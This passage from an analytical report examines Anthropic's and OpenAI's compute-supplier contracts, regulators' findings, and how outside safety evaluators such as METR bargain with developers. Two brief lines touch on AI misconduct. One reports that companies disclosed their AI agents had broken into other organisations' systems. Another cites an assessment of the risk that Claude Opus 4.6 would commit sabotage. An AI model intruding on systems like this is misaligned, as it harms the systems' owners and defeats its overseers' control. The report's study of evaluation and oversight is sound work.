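However, the comparison includes only suppliers that each company eventually used, which makes a preference harder to detect. If OpenAI could have chosen from 20 suppliers, random choice would produce only 4.8 repeats on average, about half the real number. Outsiders don't know how many suppliers had enough capacity to sell, so they can't tell which number to use.

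Microsoft's share of OpenAI's deals since June 2024 could easily be due to chance. Microsoft has four of those 13 deals, and if OpenAI chose among seven suppliers at random, at least one would get four or more about 60% of the time. Microsoft has seven of all 16 deals, and at least one supplier would get that many by chance only about 3% of the time. But three of the seven date from before June 2024, when OpenAI had promised to use no other cloud.

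### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

The table gives the main terms of Anthropic's largest compute contracts. It is based mainly on *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the Broadcom terms come from Reuters and UA.News.

| Supplier | Must Anthropic pay for capacity it does not use? | When can Anthropic leave? | Supplier's further financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, up to the minimum | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches computing milestones |
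| Google | Yes, up to the minimum | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem | Up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and conditions in other compute contracts |
| Microsoft | Yes, up to the minimum | After a serious, unfixed breach; it can also drop capacity that Microsoft never delivered | None known |
| Broadcom | Yes, as rent | If Broadcom defaults | Up to $42 billion in loans towards the rent |
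| SpaceX | Yes, until it can leave | With 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 | None known |

Amazon and Google are the oldest suppliers in the table and have some of the strictest terms, while SpaceX is the newest and has the loosest. If trust explained these relationships, the pattern should be the reverse, because the oldest partners would need the fewest formal protections.

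This is weaker evidence against trust than it looks, because the suppliers are selling different things. Amazon developed its Rainier data-centre campus for Anthropic's models, according to Mint, and would have to find another use for it if Anthropic left. SpaceX began by renting out Colossus 1, which it had already built. A supplier that builds for one customer has good reason to want a long commitment, even if it trusts that customer.

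SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice, which is a risk for Anthropic while computing power is scarce. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the contracts could end as early as late April and late June 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, three months' notice would cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion, a small part of the contracts' $120.5 billion maximum.

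On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, the SpaceX deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the company would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report of either side giving notice by 17 November.

The length of a contract also affects whether a supplier keeps informal promises, such as giving a customer early access to new chips. In the earlier example of cooperation, a firm kept such promises only if its discount factor was at least 0.5. Suppose a supplier discounts the future by 10% a year. If the customer can leave after 90 days, the supplier's discount factor over that period is about 0.98, so it has good reason to keep its word. If the customer must stay for ten years, the factor is only 0.39. On this reasoning,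 Amazon's informal promises would be unreliable if it had only the existing contract to lose. But Anthropic buys more capacity every few months, so it can punish a broken promise by giving the next contract to someone else.

#### Shares and loans

A supplier that owns part of its customer could use its shares to influence whom the customer buys from. Anthropic's agreements restrict this by limiting Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. Mint reports that Amazon's shares give it no votes, board seat or right to send a board observer. The companies may have set Google's limit just below 15% to stay under a legal threshold.

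Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake after the share offering at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Amazon's stake exceeds its 12% limit, which it chose not to waive, so the limit presumably uses a different measure of ownership. If Amazon converted all its loans into shares, it would own 23.8%.

Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that it could not convert without exceeding its limit. When they fall due, Amazon can demand cash or deduct them from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. For example, if Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion when a $1 billion loan fell due, it could pay $1 billion and cancel the loan. This right to deduct protects Amazon if Anthropic runs short of cash. It also gives Amazon a reason to keep trading with Anthropic, because Amazon can use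 it only while it owes Anthropic money.

The conditions on new financing also protect the suppliers. Amazon provides more money as Anthropic's computing capacity grows, and Google can defer part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic has exceeded those targets in the past, according to Zinner. A supplier that relied on trust would have less need for such conditions, though an investor that answers to shareholders might insist on them even with a partner it trusted completely.

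UA.News reports that Broadcom's loans to Anthropic have a standard interest rate of 9%, which rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet revenue conditions. Broadcom could then also convert the loans into shares at 85% of the market price, getting $100 worth of shares for every $85 of debt. The terms become harshest when Anthropic is least able to find money elsewhere, which fits calculation and dependence better than trust.

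### How take-or-pay favours the old supplier

Suppose a developer needs 100 units of computing power and has a take-or-pay contract to buy them all from one supplier at 10 each. A rival offers the same service for 6. The table shows the developer's bill if it moves 40 units to the rival.

| | Stay with the old supplier | Move 40 units, with take-or-pay | Move 40 units, without take-or-pay |
|---|---|---|---|
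| Old supplier's bill | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Rival's bill | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,240 | 840 |

The move would save the developer 160 without the take-or-pay term, but with the term it adds 240 to the developer's costs, because the developer pays for those 40 units twice. The rival cannot win the work by cutting its price, since even at a price of zero the developer would only break even. It would have to offer something better, such as chips that earned the developer at least 6 more per unit.

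Now suppose the developer's needs grow to 140 units. Buying the extra 40 from the old supplier at 10 each would cost 400, while the rival would charge 240. The commitment to the first 100 units doesn't affect that choice, so take-or-pay protects a supplier's existing sales but does not help it win the customer's new business. Anthropic has followed this pattern, staying with Amazon and Google while signing up new suppliers.

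A minimum that applies to a whole contract is also less restrictive than a yearly one. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until 2036, so the company might use less than expected in one year and catch up in another. But the minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft average about $35 billion a year, almost twice the rate at which Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic's growth stalled, it would have little reason to buy from anyone else.

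By contrast, Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to move large customers onto contracts like those it has with its suppliers, with lower prices in return for a fixed minimum payment over several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, much less than its own commitments. Companies on both sides of the market evidently trade minimum payments for discounts, which supports the calculation explanation.

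Take-or-pay clauses can explain why a developer keeps using a supplier, but not why it signed the first contract. They also cannot directly explain the repeats in the count, because each one required a new decision. They could explain them indirectly if years of using one supplier's chips made it expensive to switch to another's.

### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied these costs in three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered all five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the FTC staff's findings, based on information from the companies up to September 2024. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

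They found two kinds of obstacles to switching providers. Spending commitments, and in some cases exclusive rights, made it expensive or impossible for a developer to use another cloud. Technical differences made a move slow even when the contract allowed it. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Developers who change chips also have to rewrite some of their software, because Nvidia's and Amazon's programming tools each work only with their own company's chips.

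The study contains evidence of dependence on both sides. In 2023, AI chips were so scarce that one developer said it was impossible to get AI servers from a major cloud company without an existing contract or payment in advance. So an existing customer could get capacity that a newcomer could not, whether or not the supplier trusted it more. The same year, one of these cloud companies wrote that it was turning away start-ups that could not commit to long deals.

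The cloud companies also worried about what they would lose without their partners. One feared missing the chance to develop important technology if it waited for its own models to mature. Another wanted to keep a leading developer from training only on a competitor's chips. In Emerson's terms, this is closer to high cohesion, where each side needs the other, than to one side having power over the other.

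There is less evidence about trust. The FTC found that employees in at least one partnership could work inside the other company, and that developers met their suppliers regularly to solve technical problems. Such contact could build personal trust. But at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data, so sharing confidential information does not prove that the companies trusted each other.

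The study has had little visible effect on the contracts. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which a second FTC commissioner joined, dissented from part of it. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the study's significance as uncertain. Since the study, Microsoft has given up its exclusive rights over OpenAI, while spending commitments have grown. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon required $4 billion over five years, or $0.8 billion a year, compared with an average of $11 billion a year now.

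#### The UK merger decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several of the same partnerships to decide whether they amounted to mergers. UK law recognises three levels of control, the lowest being "material influence" over another company's policy. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the CMA believed Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA then had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained the next level, de facto control. It concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had not, so there was no merger to review.

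The CMA's view that Microsoft had influence from the start fits the dependence explanation, since OpenAI then had no other cloud supplier. But a company can also gain influence by investing. The CMA's legal question was how much influence Microsoft had, not why OpenAI kept signing new agreements with the company.

The CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because, according to the law firm Steptoe, the deal met neither the turnover test nor the share-of-supply test. The CMA can review a deal only if it meets at least one of them. The outcome is therefore not evidence for or against Amazon's influence over Anthropic.

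The authority addressed dependence more directly when it examined Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* reports that the authority found the companies' agreements too small to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft, and therefore to give Microsoft influence over Mistral's policy. So a compute contract does not automatically create dependence, even when the supplier is one of the world's largest.

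The inquiry into Google and Anthropic shows that published terms can be incomplete. The companies had a side letter, a separate agreement that gave Google certain rights. They signed the earliest version in October 2022, but the CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Outsiders have less access than a regulator, so they may not know about other agreements like this one.

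### The argument over circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends much of the money on the supplier's products. By early 2025 Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. One cloud company told journalists that separate teams made its investment and cloud decisions. FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

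A supplier may invest in a developer that buys its computing partly to limit its losses. Suppose it invests 10 in a developer, which spends 8 on computing that costs the supplier 5 to provide. If the developer then fails, the supplier loses its investment but keeps a profit of 3, for a net loss of 7. This advantage exists only if the capacity would otherwise have stood idle. If another customer would have paid 8 for it, the supplier could have earned the same 3 without investing anything, so the failed investment costs it the full 10.

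Critics object that circular deals make demand look stronger than it is and spread losses if demand falls. Broadcom's guarantee on $63 billion of equipment for Anthropic could spread losses in this way. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom makes up any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if the debt were $100 and the equipment sold for $50, Broadcom would pay $22.50 and the lenders would lose $27.50. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum loss at about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

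Suppliers and developers reply that somebody has to pay for scarce capacity before it exists. Anthropic buys computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. By June 2026 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) argues that this promise to pay allows other companies to finance the buildings and equipment. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, considers guarantees like Broadcom's necessary for competing with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers.

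Anthropic's recent results support the case for buying computing early. Rijo reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing.

The need to pay in advance explains long commitments better than it explains investments by suppliers. Anthropic was short of chips, but it did not obviously need the suppliers' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had used a net $9.4 billion or so of investors' money, so investments by suppliers cannot have paid for much of its computing so far. It also had not drawn any of Google's additional $20 billion by then.

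Anthropic may need its reserves later. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, according to EconoTimes, and much more after that. Its share offering raised its reserves further. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. It had told investors that an offering could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of funding, which suggests that its suppliers' financing had restricted those choices.

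The criticism applies better to OpenAI. Its costs in 2025 were reportedly $34 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion, and capefearadvisors calculates that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. By that estimate, OpenAI's revenue would not have covered even its payments to Microsoft. It needed investors' money for the rest of its costs, though Microsoft was only one of its investors.

A developer's promise to pay helps a supplier borrow and build, but it also means that trouble at one company can quickly spread to the other. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some suppliers rely on outside financing, and that capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that financing becomes unavailable.

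### Which explanation fits each relationship?

The published terms give some support to calculation and dependence in every relationship, but in different proportions.

| Relationship | Best explanation | Main evidence | What the terms cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Dependence at first, then calculation | OpenAI had no other cloud until 2024; in 2025 it twice bought more from Microsoft while gaining more freedom | Whether trust between managers helped them agree |
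| Anthropic and Amazon | Dependence on both sides | A campus for Anthropic's models, long minimums, and Amazon's sales of Claude | Which company needs the other more |
| Anthropic and Google, with Broadcom | Dependence that earlier deals probably deepened | Commitments to Google's type of chip from both suppliers | Whether Anthropic prefers these chips or would find it too costly to change |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | Calculation | A minimum payment, with the right to drop undelivered capacity | Whether Anthropic had a good alternative |
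| Anthropic and SpaceX | Calculation, under pressure from a shortage | Rapid extensions, but short notice for both sides | Whether either would stay if computing power were plentiful |
| DeepSeek and Huawei | Dependence | Export controls leave DeepSeek few other sources of chips | Almost everything, because they have published no contract |

Anthropic depends less on any single supplier than the size of its contracts suggests. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it has already done some of the work needed to switch between them. Emerson would expect a dependent partner to develop alternatives in this way. But the alternatives help only if they have spare capacity, and Anthropic's suppliers have had little.

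Habit explains these deals poorly, because managers who renewed out of habit would tend to copy the last contract, and Microsoft and OpenAI have repeatedly changed who may supply computing power and who may sell the results. Habit could still influence which supplier a developer calls first, but that influence would not appear in a contract.

Trust is the hardest explanation to test because two companies that trust each other may still write strict contracts to satisfy lenders and shareholders. They may also trust each other on engineering but not on money.

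The end of SpaceX's initial periods, in January and March 2027, will give the first evidence of what Anthropic does when it is free to leave one of its largest suppliers. If it stays during a shortage, dependence would explain the decision as well as satisfaction would. Giving notice and then signing again at a lower price would suggest calculation. Trust or habit would be the more likely explanation only if Anthropic stayed on the same terms while a cheaper supplier had suitable capacity.

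## What changes when a partner is not seeking profit?

Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX sell computing power to make money. Most evaluators are nonprofits or government bodies, and some test models without charging the developer. Like a company, a nonprofit or government evaluator may return to a developer out of trust, calculation, dependence or habit. But it can also accept work that loses money or turn down work that pays well.

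### Four motives besides profit

Christine Oliver's *Determinants of Interorganizational Relationships* (1990) proposes six reasons why organisations of any kind form partnerships. A law may require the partnership (necessity), or one organisation may want power over another (asymmetry). The two may share a goal (reciprocity). They may hope to save money (efficiency), make their situation more predictable (stability) or improve their standing with others (legitimacy). Any one of these reasons can be enough, and several can apply at once.

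Four non-commercial motives matter most in AI testing. A safety mission is the aim of making AI less dangerous, whether or not anyone notices. A public mandate is a government body's duty to the public. Legitimacy is outsiders' belief that an organisation behaves properly. Shared convictions are beliefs that individuals at both organisations hold, so the partnership may lose them when those people leave.

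| Motive | Example | What could end the partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mission | METR's aim of publishing evidence about AI risks | The tests stop being useful |
| Public mandate | The US government's interest in national security | A new government has other priorities |
| Legitimacy | A developer's wish to reassure its customers | The public stops believing the evaluator |
| Shared convictions | Staff on both sides who fear losing control of AI | Those people leave or fall out |

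*The Legitimacy of Strategic Alliances* (Dacin, 2007) lists legitimacy among the known reasons that ordinary companies, too, form alliances, along with sharing risk and getting round trade barriers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that safety frameworks should promote "accountability and public trust", according to AP's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026).

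A developer that mainly wants legitimacy may care more about an evaluator's name than its findings. METR has tried to keep developers from getting more credit than its work justifies. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### Universities and government in biotechnology

Biotechnology offers the best-documented comparison, because its companies work closely with universities, nonprofit hospitals and government institutes. In *Network Dynamics and Field Evolution*, Powell, White and colleagues (2005) followed 482 biotechnology companies and more than 2,300 partners of other kinds from 1988 to 1999. By 1993 Harvard and MIT were at the centre of the network. A year later the best-connected organisation was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

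Powell and colleagues checked whether companies chose nonprofit and government partners differently from commercial ones. The same factors predicted both kinds of partnership, though some mattered more for one kind than the other. The two exceptions were investments by venture capital firms and dealings with suppliers of research tools and equipment. In biotechnology, what the partners did together mattered more than whether one of them sought a profit. If AI is similar, the factors that predict testing partnerships may differ from those that predict compute partnerships, even when a company does the testing.

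Of the 7,314 agreements that the biotechnology companies made after 1988, 1,382 (19%) were with an existing or former partner. The share for AI tests was 75%, but AI developers have far fewer evaluators to choose from.

Powell and colleagues also estimated which of its past partners a company would choose again. For partners outside biotechnology, each additional past agreement multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.26, while each year since the first agreement multiplied them by 0.86. At those rates, about 19 months cancels the advantage of one extra agreement, so a long history helped little unless the partners kept signing new agreements. These figures cover drug companies and investors as well as nonprofits, and they compare past partners only with each other, not with newcomers.

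The NIH spent about 80% of its budget on grants to outside researchers, so a company had a financial reason to work with it again. An AI evaluator brings the developer no money and may report unfavorable results, which weakens the comparison with AI.

### What an unpaid evaluator will accept

Suppose an evaluator values a test's benefit to safety, *B*, at a weight *w*. The test costs the evaluator *c*, and the developer pays it *p*. The evaluator accepts if *wB* + *p* − *c* is positive, so it is indifferent when

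*B* = (*c* − *p*)/*w*

If the evaluator gives a test's benefit a weight of 0.5, bears a cost of 2 and receives no payment, it is indifferent between accepting and refusing when the benefit is 4. It accepts a test with a benefit of 5, which is worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 to it, and refuses one with a benefit of 3, which is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. An evaluator that cared only about money would refuse both, so the first partnership forms only because of the evaluator's mission.

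It also gives the developer room to restrict access. Suppose full access would produce a benefit of 10. The developer can offer fewer days or withhold documents until the benefit is barely above 4, and the evaluator will still accept. Almost 6 of the possible 10 is lost, although both sides agreed freely.

How much safety benefit the developer can offer depends on what it gains from the test. Suppose an outside evaluation is worth 6 to the developer in credibility, and each unit of safety benefit reduces that gain by 0.5 through staff time and the risk of leaks. The developer's net gain is then 6 − 0.5*B*, where *B* is the safety benefit. If *B* is 4, the developer gains 4 and the evaluator breaks even. If *B* is 8, each gains 2. A developer with several willing evaluators can insist on a safety benefit close to 4, while an evaluator that the public trusts far more than any other can hold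 out for more.

| Change to the example | Lowest benefit the evaluator accepts |
|---|---|
| No change | 4 |
| The evaluator cares more about safety (a weight of 0.8) | 2.5 |
| The developer pays it 1 | 2 |
| It could do other work worth 1 to it | 6 |
| It expects the test to do 3 units of harm by falsely reassuring the public | 7 |

An evaluator that cares more about safety is easier to exploit, unless it also worries about false reassurance. Paying the evaluator doesn't protect it either, because once its costs are covered, it is willing to accept a less useful test. It is better protected if it has other worthwhile work to do.

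An evaluator's mission can also stop it from repeating a partnership. If the first test of a new kind of model has a benefit of 7 and a test of a slightly improved successor has a benefit of 3, an unpaid evaluator does the first and refuses the second, even if it gets on well with the developer. A paid evaluator would continue as long as the fee covered its costs. This may be one reason METR, which takes no fees, reported on only three of the seven recent OpenAI releases that Apollo tested.

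METR's early 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI partly fits the example. Any of the four companies could withdraw without the public knowing, up until it approved the use of its confidential information. Each could also remove such information from the report, and METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these terms. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant.

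But METR got more than the least it would accept. Some of the companies had the right to approve its final report under earlier agreements, but none did this time. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask permission. The improvement over its earlier terms suggests that METR had some bargaining power, perhaps because the companies wanted the credibility it could give them.

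Other evaluators have had less success. When SecureBio got only a few days with OpenAI's Astra model, it narrowed its assessment and went ahead. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept money from AI companies. It lists charitable foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR says in *Why donate?* that support from a wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent.

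METR once allowed donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding in total, according to an earlier fundraising post by its founder, Elizabeth Barnes (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This protects METR from one kind of pressure but also excludes some of the people most likely to understand its work and have money to give.

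Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the companies they examine.

In the bargaining example, donations that support an evaluator's other research strengthen its position, because it can continue that research if it refuses a test. Fees weaken its position in any single negotiation, but they can grow with the amount of testing, while donations may not. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay for evaluators' work and says they need a viable business model.

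METR refuses money from the developers but still depends on them for access to their unreleased models. That access can matter more than a fee to an organisation whose mission is to publish evidence about AI risks.

### Free and donated computing

Developers also give evaluators free use of their models. METR says it uses a significant amount of this free access for its evaluations, research and engineering. If free use lowers the cost of a test from 2 to 1 in the example, the evaluator will accept a benefit as low as 2, just as if the developer had paid it 1. If the evaluator also relies on free use for other research, it has more to lose by refusing a test.

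Evaluators can avoid this problem by getting computing power from someone else. The philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI trends, $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support that October, according to Epoch's *Funders*. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time contributed by public agencies and companies.

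Donated computing is enough for many tests but not for building frontier models. Anthropic would spend $600,000 in about eight minutes at the full rate of its SpaceX contracts. Donors and public computing centres also cannot provide unreleased models. Evaluators can use public computing to develop tests and study models that anyone can download, but they need the developer's permission for everything else.

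### Government testers

The 2024 agreements that gave the US institute access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were voluntary. The testing framework that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026 is also voluntary. It lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release (Newsday, 2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that some operators of critical infrastructure would also get early access, and that the review period in earlier drafts was 90 days instead of 30.

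In the bargaining example, a shorter period would suggest that the government was willing to accept less. But the government may have shortened the period for its own reasons, since its mandate includes economic strength as well as safety. Trump had postponed signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just enough to meet the 20 that are often necessary under the evaluators' voluntary standard.

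The order also gives developers a reason to cooperate. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's purposes as securing public and private computer systems against attack, protecting American intellectual property from theft, and developing the country's AI capabilities. A developer worried about foreign spies may therefore see the government as an ally.

A government's priorities can change after an election. Trump repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules within hours of returning to office in January 2025. AP reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, later said the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need to rebuild what it had dismantled. Yet the US institute's relationship with OpenAI continued under the new president, and the institute, under its new name, was testing ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

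A public mandate can also conflict with legitimacy. Keeping a test's rules secret may protect national security, but people are unlikely to find the test reassuring if they can't see them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected that the government's testing framework was confidential and asked Trump to publish it.

Governments could be customers or rivals for nonprofit testers. METR has said that whether it expands its evaluation work depends partly on whether governments require developers to give access, and on whether governments hire outsiders or do the testing themselves.

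### The effective altruism dispute

Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Its critics say that evaluators are too close to the movement and to the companies they test. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing safety groups too closely tied to the leading companies.

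Curi gives two examples involving METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

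METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

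The critics worry about two biases, which would push an evaluator in opposite directions. Someone who believes that AI threatens humanity might exaggerate a model's dangers, while someone whose friends or spouse work for the developer might play them down. METR's answers about money and dates address only the second worry. Its conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low is some evidence against exaggeration, but a single judgement is not conclusive.

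The field's small size also doesn't fully answer the charge that it is insular. It explains why evaluators and developers know each other, but a field can also stay small because its members hire and recommend people they already know. Personal contact matters in other industries too. Powell and colleagues found that biotechnology companies in the same region had about twice the odds of forming a first partnership with each other. One way to test for bias would be to give two evaluators, one of them from outside the movement, equal access to the same model and compare their reports.

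### From chosen partners to required ones

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, each company promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls on its models
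- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee to oversee the process

The accord's stated purpose is largely legitimacy. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text says that its steps will give the companies, their customers and the public confidence in the technology, and that governments might eventually turn them into law.

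The Accord currently has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the Accord contains no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

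On 3 December the White House announced that all six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They must also form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before any testing has been done.

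A partnership formed under the Accord is still a tie because each company can legally refuse it, though refusing has become harder. In Oliver's terms, the reason for hiring an evaluator is moving from legitimacy towards necessity.

#### Who gains from the deadline?

The four-week deadline favours evaluators that developers already know, because it leaves little time to check a newcomer's security, agree on confidentiality and decide what it may publish. OpenAI has said that its November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire meet its commitments under the Accord. Apollo and METR had worked with OpenAI many times, but the other two had no known engagements with it, so the advantage of familiarity was only partial.

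SpaceX and Nvidia will provide a better test, because neither has a published record with an outside evaluator. If both choose METR or Apollo, the reputation those evaluators earned at other developers probably helped. But METR and Apollo may be too busy. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Consulting firms have more staff, and companies such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. The White House's doubts about the established safety groups could also help these firms.

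When biotechnology companies formed a first tie with an organisation outside biotechnology, each tie that organisation already had lowered its odds of being chosen by about 8%, and being in its first year in the network raised them by 66%. But Powell and colleagues also found that each additional independent chain of partners linking an organisation to others raised its odds by about two-thirds. An evaluator that works with several developers might have a similar advantage. However, the biotechnology companies were often looking for new science or new investors, whereas a developer hiring an auditor to reassure the public has more reason to want a familiar name.

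The Accord may also favour undemanding evaluators. It makes having an evaluator more valuable to the developer but sets no minimum for access. In the bargaining example, a developer could hire a firm with no safety mission, which would accept a test with no benefit as long as its fee covered its costs. A law that required a benefit of at least 8 would prevent this. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo similarly argues that only laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be can change the balance of power.

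#### The EU's rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States, but according to NPR its AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. It asks signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for an evaluator and found none.

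The exception for a failed search could matter while the field is so small. If regulators use past work to judge whether an evaluator is qualified, established evaluators will have another advantage.

The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. A test the Commission imposed would not be a tie between the evaluator and the developer, because the developer would not have agreed to it. The evaluator would not need the developer's goodwill to get access, though it might still want that goodwill for other work.

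### Do developers' own missions constrain them?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they exist to make advanced AI go well for humanity, and a nonprofit foundation has a formal role in OpenAI's governance. If these missions affect their decisions, we would expect both companies to sometimes accept outside scrutiny that costs them money.

There is some evidence that AI firms accept outside scrutiny voluntarily. No law required Anthropic to give METR desks in its offices or OpenAI to admit four evaluators. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements partly because they were voluntary, but argues that they fall short of what Sam Altman had promised. The Accord's signatories also said they were committed to outside audits whether or not the law required them.

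Commercial motives could also explain the same facts. Several companies had just disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and customers wanted reassurance. Voluntary audits might also help prevent stricter laws. According to CNBC, critics compare letting AI companies write their own rules to relying on the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Thezvi notes that OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise of employee-like access, and suspects that the company is retreating from that promise.

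A sincere mission may also be too weak to change what a developer does. In the bargaining example, the developer loses 0.5 for each unit of safety benefit it provides. If it values that unit at 0.2, it still has a net loss of 0.3, so it restricts access just as a developer with no mission would. It offers full access only if it values safety at more than 0.5 per unit. Restrictions therefore don't prove a mission is insincere. A developer may also restrict access because it believes leaks would be dangerous in themselves.

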